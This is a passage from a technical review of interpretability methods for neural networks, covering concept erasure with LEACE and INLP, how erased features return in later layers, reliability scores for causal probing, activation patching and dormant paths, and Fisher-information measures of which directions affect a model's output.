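The simplest way for removed information to come back is for attention to copy it from another position. If a researcher erases grammatical number only from the vector at "bark" in "the dogs bark", the next attention layer can copy it back from "dogs". If copying is the only way number returns, erasing it at every position will keep it undecodable in later layers.

This test works only if the erasure covers every place that stores the feature. Elazar and colleagues left BERT's special tokens unedited, so attention could have copied the feature back from them. An eraser fitted to each word's own part of speech can also miss copies stored at other words. For example, the vector at "bark" may still record that the previous word was a noun.

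Another test is to freeze attention by replacing the heads' outputs at the edited position with their averages over many inputs. If the feature still returns, the MLP must have restored it. Outputs from an unedited run are unsuitable replacements because they may contain the feature.

An MLP needs only a single vector. LEACE makes the class means equal, but two coordinates can still vary together differently in each class. Suppose b is +1 for photographs with water in the background and −1 for those with land, a is an unrelated number that averages zero, and the erased vector is (a, ab). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0). But the coordinates have the same sign for water and opposite signs for land, so an MLP can recover the background:

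|a + ab| − |a − ab| = 2|a|b

Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so four neurons are enough.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found a trace of this kind in DINOv2, an image model, while training it to classify birds. They used LEACE to erase background information at block 9. A new linear probe then had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. After the erasure, the class means matched but the covariances still differed.

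Those two layers also contain attention, which may have contributed. To isolate the MLP's effect, a researcher can train probes on the stream between each layer's attention and its MLP, or replace the MLP's output with its average. Fel and colleagues ran a similar test in a small network without attention, erasing a feature repeatedly during training. The network kept using the feature, and its accuracy right after a new erasure was 80 percent, close to the maximum possible 80.6. In a version without the nonlinear block after the erasure, accuracy fell to 50 percent, although an MLP probe still recovered the feature with an R² of 0.93.

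Finally, later components can recompute a feature from the information the model originally used to derive it. If the vector at "dogs" still identifies the word, an MLP can recompute that the word is plural. After LEACE, this takes a nonlinear step, because no weighted sum of the vector's coordinates correlates with grammatical number anymore. Neurons that each respond to a few particular words could perform this step.

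Sanghavi looked for recomputation by swapping depth between 20 pairs of images. Each swap was made at one layer and replaced only the component along the probe's direction, leaving the other 767 dimensions unchanged. After swaps at middle layers, 76 percent of the effect on the probes' predictions remained one layer later, and after swaps at early layers, less than 5 percent remained two layers later. Sanghavi concluded that each layer partly recomputes depth from the rest of the vector.

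The fading could also occur because each layer has its own probe. If two probes read different directions, the later one will detect only part of the swapped component, even when the model carries it forward unchanged. The angle between the two directions determines how large the effect should be in that case, and only a smaller effect would suggest that later layers had overwritten the swap.

A more direct test of recomputation would be to erase the feature and then replace a related feature, such as the word's identity, with its value from another input. If the recovered feature changes to match that input, the model computed it from the related feature.

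A model's behavior can recover even if no later layer represents the removed feature again, so recovery is not evidence that the feature has returned. After researchers disable a component, later components that normally cancel part of a signal may cancel less of it, which can keep the answer the same. Testing whether the feature itself has returned requires a probe at a later layer.

### Recovery in an astronomy model

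The fastest recorded recovery of removed information is in AION-1, a transformer trained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model's 12-block encoder helps predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates distance. Each galaxy enters the model as 9 brightness tokens and 576 image tokens.

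The erased property was spatial extent, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central area. The model clearly uses this property, since replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered the R² of the redshift predictions from 0.931 to 0.556. The drop was largest for the most extended galaxies. No single attention head is responsible for encoding spatial extent, since a probe on the first block's heads still reached an R² of 0.771 when the most informative of the 12 was excluded.

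Zhang and colleagues therefore erased the property from the first block's whole output. They fitted LEACE on about 54,000 galaxies, applied it to every token, and trained new linear probes at each later stage. As a control, they fitted the same kind of eraser to randomly shuffled values of spatial extent. These are the probes' R² values on about 13,500 other galaxies:

| Stage | Extent, unedited | Extent, erased | Extent, control | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
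|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| After block 2's MLP | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| End of encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

After the erasure, a linear probe could not recover the information at the edited stage. In the control, removing an arbitrary direction had almost no effect there. A single attention sublayer then restored nearly all of the lost decodability. The MLP in block 2 can't be the cause, because it runs after that sublayer.

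Zhang and colleagues leave open how the property returned, but the way they fitted the eraser suggests an explanation. Both the eraser and the probes used the average of a galaxy's token vectors, so, as they point out, the guarantee covers that average and not the individual tokens. Suppose each galaxy has two tokens, and after erasure one contains the spatial extent z and the other contains −z. The average is zero for every galaxy, so the probe fails. If a head then gives the first token three quarters of its attention and the second token one quarter, its output is 0.75z − 0.25z = z/2, and the probe succeeds again.

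Forcing every head in block 2 to attend equally to all tokens would test this explanation. Each head's output would then depend only on the average over tokens, so spatial extent should stay hidden, apart from any effect of normalization. A second test would fit a separate eraser at each of the 585 positions. If spatial extent still returned, attention or normalization must have used a nonlinear trace of it.

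The erasure lowered the redshift probes' R² at the end of the encoder by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for the control. Zhang and colleagues infer that the recovered representation doesn't fully replace the erased one. But the drop was only 0.006 right after block 2's attention, so most of the final loss arose later, as the remaining blocks added less redshift information than usual. Those blocks may have relied on spatial extent in its original form, or they may have worked less well on unfamiliar vectors. The control can't distinguish between these explanations because it matches the number of directions removed but not necessarily the size of the change.

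### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can restore a feature, erasing it at one layer may understate how much the model relies on it. To keep later layers from writing a direction back, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects it out at all 80 layers of a language model. The behavior studied, which the paper calls derailing, fell from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. However, the direction came from layer 40, so the edit would miss the feature at any layer that writes it in a different direction.

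Concept scrubbing, the layer-by-layer procedure from *LEACE*, avoids this problem by fitting a new eraser at every layer to the vectors that arrive there. INLP removes too much to be used this way. According to the paper, applying it at several layers turns a transformer's output into gibberish.

Erasing information at one layer can change the vectors that reach later layers, so an eraser fitted on the unedited model may miss some of the information there. Suppose the class means at layer 2 differ by (2, 0) in the unedited model. If an eraser changes the input to layer 1, that layer's output changes too, and the means at layer 2 might then differ by (0.5, 1). A layer 2 eraser fitted on the unedited model would remove the first coordinate and leave a difference of (0, 1), which a linear probe can read. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) gives the same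 reason for working through the layers in order when scrubbing speaker gender from speech recognition models.

*LEACE* reports scrubbing part-of-speech information from seven language models. An automatic tagger labeled the text, and each eraser was fitted on about 4 million tokens. The control removed random subspaces of the same rank at every layer. The paper also tested SAL (spectral attribute removal), a cruder eraser that also prevents linear classifiers from recovering the feature but ignores correlations between coordinates.

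The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that knows only how common each token is and ignores context:

| Model | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
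| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The paper takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The contrast with random erasure suggests that the scrubbed directions matter a great deal, but it is much less certain how much of the loss comes from part of speech itself.

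### How much of the loss is due to part of speech

After LEACE scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predict text worse than the frequency-only predictor, which uses no part-of-speech information from the context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could do at least as well as that predictor by ignoring the context, so components of these three models must be malfunctioning on the edited vectors. The LLaMA models still predict better than the frequency-only predictor, but they may have suffered some of the same damage.

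A rough calculation supports this. If knowing the parts of speech in the context helped only to narrow down the next word's part of speech, removing that information should raise the loss by no more than the entropy of the tags, which was 3.61 bits per word in Pimentel and colleagues' English data. Assuming three to four bytes per token, scrubbing raises the loss by about 3 to 4 bits per token in LLaMA-7B, which is close to that limit, and by about 8 to 10 bits in Pythia-12B, which is more than twice the limit. The limit isn't strict, because part of speech can help in other ways and some words span several tokens, but an excess as large as Pythia-12B's is hard to explain without other damage.

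LEACE and SAL both make part of speech linearly undecodable, but LLaMA-7B ends up at 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. The *LEACE* paper attributes the difference to SAL's collateral damage, and says that using SAL alone would have exaggerated the importance of part of speech. LEACE may exaggerate it too, though by less. It makes the smallest possible edit at each layer, but small errors can accumulate over dozens of layers. That could explain why LLaMA-30B is the best of the three LLaMA models before scrubbing but the worst afterwards. Another possible explanation is that larger models rely more on part of speech.

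Random erasure is a weak control for this kind of damage. It removes at most 17 or 18 directions, out of 4,096 in LLaMA-7B, and random directions probably account for far less of the vectors' variation than those that encode part of speech. A better control would change the vectors by the same amount without targeting part of speech. Giving the true tags back to the scrubbed model, as Elazar and colleagues did in their single-layer test, would also help measure how much of the loss is due to the tags.

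The procedure could also make the measured effect too small in other ways. The erasers act just after the normalization at the start of each block. In models like these, the residual connection bypasses that normalization, so the edit would change what the block reads but leave the feature in the stream. An MLP may also decode part of speech from a nonlinear trace and use it within a single layer, before the next eraser acts.

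*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* argues that such nonlinear traces had a negligible effect in its experiments, which scrubbed syntax from translation models. It bases this partly on the failure of a linear probe at the encoder's last layer, but a linear probe could not have detected nonlinear traces. Damage raises the measured increase in bits per byte and leakage lowers it, so the increase is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much these models depend on part of speech.

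## How complete and selective the interventions are

Since leakage and collateral damage distort an erasure's effect in opposite directions, researchers need to measure both before interpreting the effect. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed scores for both in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They compared erasers with counterfactual interventions, which edit a vector so that it represents a different value of a feature, such as plural instead of singular. The counterfactual interventions scored better overall, but they are poorly suited to questions about deletion.

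### Scores from validation probes

A validation probe is a classifier that researchers train separately from any probe that guides the edit. They give it the edited vector and record the probability it assigns to each value of the feature. They don't train it on edited vectors, because the model wasn't trained on them either.

The scores use total variation distance, δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

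Completeness measures how close the probe's prediction comes to the goal of the edit. For a counterfactual edit, the goal is a probability of 1 for the new value:

completeness = 1 − δ(after, goal)

For removal, the goal is equal probabilities for all k values, and a scaling factor keeps the score between 0 and 1:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(after, equal)

Selectivity measures how little the edit changes a probe's prediction of some other feature:

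selectivity = 1 − δ(before, after) / m

Here m is the largest possible distance from the original prediction, which is 1 minus the smallest probability in it. Canby and colleagues average both scores over many vectors and define reliability as their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

In an invented example, an edit is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one. If the probe then assigns plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. A probe for the number of a nearby noun assigned plural 0.8 before the edit and 0.6 afterwards, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, and reliability is 0.82. If the edit was instead meant to remove the subject's number, and the probe still assigns singular 0.8, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. With the same selectivity, reliability falls to 0.52.

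### Six ways to edit grammatical number

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock", because the subject is "boy". The methods were meant to alter BERT's encoding of the subject's grammatical number without affecting its encoding of the number of the noun just before the gap, here "keys". They edited only the vector at the masked verb.

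The two numbers are correlated in ordinary text, so Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on a sample in which the numbers were independent. This was meant to keep a probe for one number from learning to rely on the other. They left the correlation in the data for the probes that guide the edits, since most researchers would have to work with such data.

INLP and RLACE remove the feature. AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP, but pushes the vector to the chosen side of each classifier's boundary. The other three methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, are adversarial attacks, originally designed to fool image classifiers. They change the vector until an MLP probe predicts the chosen value, with a limit on how far each coordinate can move. These are the scores at the final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

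| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| PGD | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |

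AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. The nonlinear methods did better in layers 1 to 9, and FGSM and PGD had the best scores overall, at layer 4. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable at nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers, which would favor the nonlinear methods there.

Canby and colleagues also passed the edited final-layer vectors to BERT's word-prediction step. Without edits, BERT chose the right verb form 98.62 percent of the time. After AlterRep edits at most strengths, it almost always chose the wrong one. INLP had a larger effect at more reliable settings, while RLACE's effect barely changed. They conclude that more reliable edits affect the output more strongly and consistently.

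That conclusion is weaker for comparisons between counterfactual edits and removal. If BERT relies on the subject's number, a perfect counterfactual edit should make it wrong every time, lowering accuracy by almost 99 points, while perfect removal should leave it guessing, a drop of only about half that. A large effect can also come from an unreliable edit. The nonlinear methods matched AlterRep's effect only at strengths where their selectivity had fallen well below the values in the table.

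### Why removal scores so low

INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83 percent on average. The formula ignores whether the favored value is the right one, so this score doesn't show that the subject's number was still recoverable. If an eraser replaced every vector with the same vector, and the probe gave that vector a 90 percent probability of being plural, completeness would be only 0.2, although no information was left. Even if the probe always predicted the frequencies in the test data, where about 70 percent of subjects are singular, completeness would be only 0.6.

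Canby and colleagues give a related explanation for the low scores. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so the probe was never trained on a vector like the ones that removal aims to produce. They consider this a problem with removal in general, not a fault in INLP or RLACE.

A completeness score can also overstate how much information was removed. In Jiang's example of a vector that stores a feature twice, as (y, y), a validation probe might read only the first coordinate. If an eraser sets that coordinate to zero, the probe could give both values of y equal probability, for a perfect score of 1, even though the second copy is intact. A claim of deletion therefore still requires training a new probe on the edited vectors, because the validation probe measures only how the edit affects a decoder that hasn't been retrained.

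### Whether removal damages correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that erasers guided by a probe damage features that are merely correlated with the target. They proved this can happen even when the target has its own coordinates and a linear probe could predict it perfectly from those alone.

The following invented example shows how. One coordinate encodes gender and the other profession. The last column gives the vector after one round of INLP:

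| Person | Gender coordinate | Profession coordinate | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeon | 3 | −1 | (2, −2) |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 | (−2, 2) |

The sign of the gender coordinate is enough to classify everyone, but a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap. The nearest points are 1 away from the boundary if it uses gender alone and 1.41 away if it weights both coordinates equally, so it weights them equally. INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1), which leaves the female nurse and the male surgeon with the same vector. A classifier that read only the profession coordinate can no longer distinguish them, so its accuracy falls even though it never used gender.

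Mean projection and LEACE change only the gender coordinate here, because the average profession coordinate is zero for both men and women. If most of the nurses were women, the two averages would differ and these methods would change the profession coordinate too.

Kumar and colleagues found such damage in classifiers trained on synthetic data, tweets, and sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The more strongly the target was correlated with the task, the more task information INLP removed, until the classifier was guessing. When a classifier had not used the target at all, INLP either lowered its accuracy or made it start to depend on the target. They concluded that amnesic probing is flawed because it treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model used the target.

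Canby and colleagues replied that this criticism had been tested only on linear removal, and that the most serious faults generally belong to removal and not to counterfactual edits. Their scores support this reply on completeness, where INLP and RLACE did badly, but not on selectivity, where those two scored highest of the six methods. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as INLP, disturbed the nearby noun's number slightly more, and the nonlinear methods disturbed it much more. Kumar and colleagues objected mainly to damage to other features, and by this measure counterfactual edits cause at least as much damage as removal does.

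### What a counterfactual edit can show about deletion

A counterfactual edit can be fully complete without removing the original information. Suppose an edit makes every singular subject plural and every plural subject singular. A validation probe then predicts the new value every time, so completeness is 1. But a probe trained on the edited vectors can recover the subject's original grammatical number just as accurately by learning the opposite labels.

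Writing the same value into every vector comes closer to deletion, but it can leave another copy of the information behind. For example, if a vector stores singular as (1, 1), an edit might change it to (−5, 1). A validation probe that adds the coordinates would confidently predict plural, even though the second coordinate still identifies the subject as singular. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures completeness in LLaMA models and Pythia-70M with validation probes that are also never trained on edited vectors, so a high completeness score would not rule out a remaining copy either.

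Counterfactual edits are better suited to testing whether later layers respond to a feature in a particular form, but a response doesn't show that the information was there before the edit. If the model had cancelled a plural mark by layer 10, but a head in layer 12 could still read that direction, writing the mark back in would change the output. This would show that the head can use the mark, even though the model had deleted it.

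### Activation patching and dormant paths

Activation patching uses values copied from another run of the model instead of invented ones. A researcher runs the model on a source input, saves one component's activations, and then substitutes them for that component's activations during a run on a base input. If the output changes toward the source's answer, the component carries something that matters to the difference between the inputs. Huang and Chang used this method when they swapped object vectors between images.

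Patching can also copy only part of a vector. To patch along a direction d of length 1, the researcher changes the base vector to

base + [d · (source − base)] d

and leaves everything perpendicular to d as it was. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction, or a larger subspace, whose patch gives the desired output.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work by activating an otherwise dormant path. Its simplest example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output is always x. The first coordinate varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

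Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output exactly, even though the patch doesn't change the third coordinate, which normally carries the signal. The output changes because the difference between the two inputs in the first coordinate makes the second coordinate nonzero.

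Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to try to make the model give the wrong name. The middle column of the table shows the average percentage of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removed. A value above 100 percent means the preference reversed.

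| Patched at layer 8 | Preference removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction learned by DAS in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part that cannot | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction learned by DAS in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

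The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. DAS therefore has many disconnected directions it can combine with dormant ones. Makelov and colleagues consider patches of the residual stream less prone to this problem, and further experiments supported the direction they found there.

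### Whether the dormant path is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see such effects as facts about how networks represent information, and would treat well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure.

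Wu and colleagues also argued that Makelov and colleagues' test rejects good explanations. The test discards the part of a direction that can't affect the output and checks whether patching along the rest still works. Wu and colleagues applied it to the third coordinate of the small network, which plainly carries the signal. Patching from 5 into 1 then gave an output of only 1.8, so the test appeared to reject the right direction.

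However, this calculation uses a shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the line spanned by the remaining part, so that part must be scaled to length 1. The output is then 5, the full effect. But the scaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so it can't distinguish the two directions in this network. They note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden coordinates can swap the two directions' roles. They argue that no such rotation is available within a single component of a real transformer.

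Wu and colleagues raise stronger objections to the experiments. They treat a 4.2 percent success rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that the measure of preference can change a lot without changing the answer. For example, reducing the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three such shifts could reverse it. Wu and colleagues also criticize a separate experiment on factual recall, in which each DAS direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts.

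The most informative comparison in the GPT-2 results is between copying all of the MLP's activations, which moved the preference slightly the wrong way, and copying one learned direction, which removed almost half of it. The MLP's ordinary response to the change in name order therefore can't explain the effect of the learned patch, whether or not one calls that effect an illusion.

### Learned edits in newer and larger models

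Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed why edits often create vectors that the model never produces on its own. Suppose the natural vectors for a class fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though both original points are on its edge. They measured how far vectors departed from the natural ones after edits along mean differences, reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, and a version of DAS. These departures are harmless if later layers ignore them, but they can activate hidden paths. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a training penalty kept DAS edits closer to natural vectors without reducing their accuracy.

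Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned patches with copying the whole vector at the same place. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base vectors, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the vector. For small changes, patching along d changes the output by about

(w · d)(d · Δ)

Over any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of copying everything. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying everything only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying everything has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. In the simplest form of the dormant-path problem, w is (0, 1) instead, and copying everything has no effect, but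 the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

Copying the source's entire final vector reproduces the source's output exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied DAS to this vector in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With its usual training loss, which rewards ever larger effects, DAS exceeded the effect of the full copy in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that effect. When they changed only the loss, so that it targeted the full copy's effect, DAS typically came within about 3 percent of it. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective.

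They also mapped earlier layers in the six smallest models, which have up to 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole vector, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the full effect. Holding attention fixed removed three quarters of their combined size, so learned patches often work by changing where later layers attend.

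A direction isn't necessarily wrong if its effect is larger than the whole vector's. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues supported with further experiments has an effect of 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting both effects and not counting the excess as evidence about the location.

A probe's accuracy doesn't predict whether an edit will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes with at least 99.9 percent accuracy in two models that handle both images and text. Editing one direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but editing one or several directions in BAGEL had no spatially selective effect.

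Patching has an advantage over edits like AlterRep for testing deletion, because a patch along d changes nothing unless the source and base vectors differ along d. If patching along one fixed direction works across many new pairs of inputs, the vectors must still carry information that distinguishes the inputs in each pair. But the output may change through a path the model doesn't normally use, so the patch is better evidence that the information is present than that the model uses it. Copying the whole vector is a better test of use, but it can miss a feature that the model also carries at other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched at most two parts of the sentence at once, so some of their 4,300 locations may contribute to the output only in larger combinations.

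## Information that stays readable but does not affect the output

A feature can remain in the residual stream up to the last layer without influencing any prediction. Someone who sees only the model's answers can mistake this for deletion, because the model behaves as if the feature were gone.

### How later layers can ignore a direction

Heads and MLPs normalize the stream and multiply it by weight matrices. Even if every later matrix maps a direction to zero, a value written along it can still affect the output, because normalization divides the whole vector by its size. A larger value along that direction therefore shrinks everything else. A direction has no effect if normalization removes it before measuring the size. GPT-2 has one such direction. Its normalization first subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate does not change any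 component's input. A linear probe on the raw stream could still read a feature stored this way.

Exact cases like this are probably rare. In Mistral-7B, each MLP multiplies a 4,096-dimensional vector by matrices with 14,336 rows, and almost any matrix of that shape responds at least slightly to every direction. More often, components probably respond to a direction, but the response barely changes the output. For example, it may raise every token's logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

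### Fisher information as a measure of effect

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change to a vector affects the model's predictions. Let p(y | h) be the probability that the model gives to next token y when the residual stream contains the vector h, and let g(y) be the gradient of log p(y | h) with respect to h. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[g(y) g(y)ᵀ]

where the average is over tokens drawn from the model's own prediction. If a small change δ is added to h, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

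KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its slope there is zero and the formula has no linear term. F is the curvature of the divergence at that point. Small changes in directions where F is close to zero barely affect the output.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, where the first has probability p and the difference between their logits is w · h. The Fisher information matrix is then F = p(1 − p) wwᵀ, and changes to h at right angles to w have no effect on the output. If a change shifts the logit difference by 0.2, the KL divergence between the original and changed output distributions is about 0.005 nats when p is 0.5, but only about 0.0002 nats when p is 0.99. The same direction can therefore matter for one prompt and hardly matter for another.

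The formula can also be badly wrong for large changes. If an edit lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, the true divergence is 0.64 nats, but the formula gives 0.10.

### Discarding the most sensitive directions

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, studied whether adding noise to stored vectors can hide the prompts they came from. As part of this work, Bell looked for the 128 directions at a middle layer to which each model's predictions were most sensitive. One edit discarded these directions and another kept only these directions. The remaining layers then ran on the edited vector. The table gives the median KL divergence from the original predictions, in nats:

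| Model | Dimensions | 128 directions discarded | Only those 128 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 7.01 | 4.26 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.201 | 10.54 |

In the four newer models, discarding the supposedly most sensitive directions barely changed the predictions, although Fisher information would suggest a large effect. Bell acknowledges this discrepancy and proposes that later layers can recover from this particular edit.

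For the largest models, a simpler explanation is that the discarded directions were chosen almost arbitrarily. Bell estimated them from the gradients of the loss on only 200 prompts. In Mistral-7B, the top 128 directions held 99 percent of the squared gradient in one sample of 200 prompts, but only 6.7 percent in a second sample. On average, 128 random directions would hold about 3.1 percent. Most of the discarded directions were therefore not the ones to which Mistral is generally most sensitive. Removing such a set, 3 percent of a vector's directions, might well do little harm, while keeping only 3 percent would do a great deal. Bell reports the instability and warns against treating these directions as a stable property of the larger models.

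This explanation is less convincing for TinyLlama and Phi-2, where Bell used 2,000 prompts. Their vectors may instead have only small components along the sensitive directions. Setting a component to zero changes little if it was already close to zero, even if the model would respond strongly to a larger change.

In GPT-2 Small, the directions do seem to matter. Keeping only them changed the predictions by 2.97 nats, compared with 6.34 for keeping only 128 random directions. But the contrast with newer models depends partly on the number of directions. When Bell used 32 directions instead of 128, discarding them changed the predictions by 2.28 nats and keeping only them changed the predictions by 5.18, the same order as in Mistral. The edit also zeroes any part of the vector that is the same for every prompt, so some of the change may not come from lost information.

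A better test would estimate the directions from far more prompts than the vector has dimensions, replace the discarded components with their averages, and compare the result with discarding random directions. Bell's result shows that Mistral can usually predict the next token without these 128 directions, but it doesn't show that the directions Mistral is most sensitive to have no effect on its output.

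Bell built a clearer case, a 12-layer model designed to hold information that has little effect on its output. A "trunk" of 128 coordinates produces the logits, and the other 640 coordinates can influence the trunk only through a gate that starts almost closed. After training, 128 directions held more than 99 percent of the squared gradient, compared with 21 to 24 percent in an ordinary model of similar size. Yet 90 to 93 percent of the squared distance between different prompts' vectors lay outside those directions. Most of the difference between the prompts' vectors therefore had little effect on the next token. The design made the model much worse at predicting text, with a loss of 5.80 nats per token against 4.23 for the ordinary model.

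### A signal that marks memorized text

*Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the study in which Pythia-70M kept reciting memorized text after a probe's direction was removed, tested its probe on passages not used in training. The researchers chose seven texts that the model had memorized, including software licenses and the "lorem ipsum" placeholder, and paired each with an unmemorized paraphrase. They trained the probe on six pairs and tested it on the seventh, with 24 neutral openings before each text. To correct for differences in wording, they subtracted from the probe's accuracy the accuracy of a similar probe trained to distinguish two unmemorized paraphrases.

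This difference in accuracy fell by three quarters after the projection. The projection lowered the log-probability of the memorized texts by 0.053 to 0.116 nats per token, compared with 0.025 for ordinary text, so the direction may contribute a little to recitation.

The model can recite passages without this direction, perhaps because the probe detects only whether a passage is memorized, while reciting it requires information about each next word. A model could store every word of a license without using a signal that marks the license as memorized. Part of the signal may not reflect memorization, because an untrained copy of the model gave an average difference of 0.188 across its layers, compared with 0.323 for the trained one. In the untrained copy, however, the difference was largest at the first layer and had disappeared by the last.

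*Probe-Geometry Alignment* also reports the opposite case, in which a model stops reciting memorized strings but a probe can still detect them. The researchers took a small four-layer transformer that had memorized nine strings and trained it to imitate a similar model that had never memorized them. The lowest probability it gave to any of the strings fell from 0.98 to 0.00003. A probe could still distinguish the openings of memorized strings from control openings 92.2 percent of the time, compared with at most 66.1 percent in the model that had never memorized them.

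The equivalent evidence for Pythia-70M is weaker. Two unlearning methods reduced the log-probability of the memorized texts by 19 and 62 nats per token, while the probe's accuracy at the last layer stayed at 92.9 percent. But with so few texts, a probe can score this well by chance. When the researchers shuffled the labels and took the best result from five layers, 5 percent of shuffles reached about the same accuracy.

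### An output that later layers no longer need

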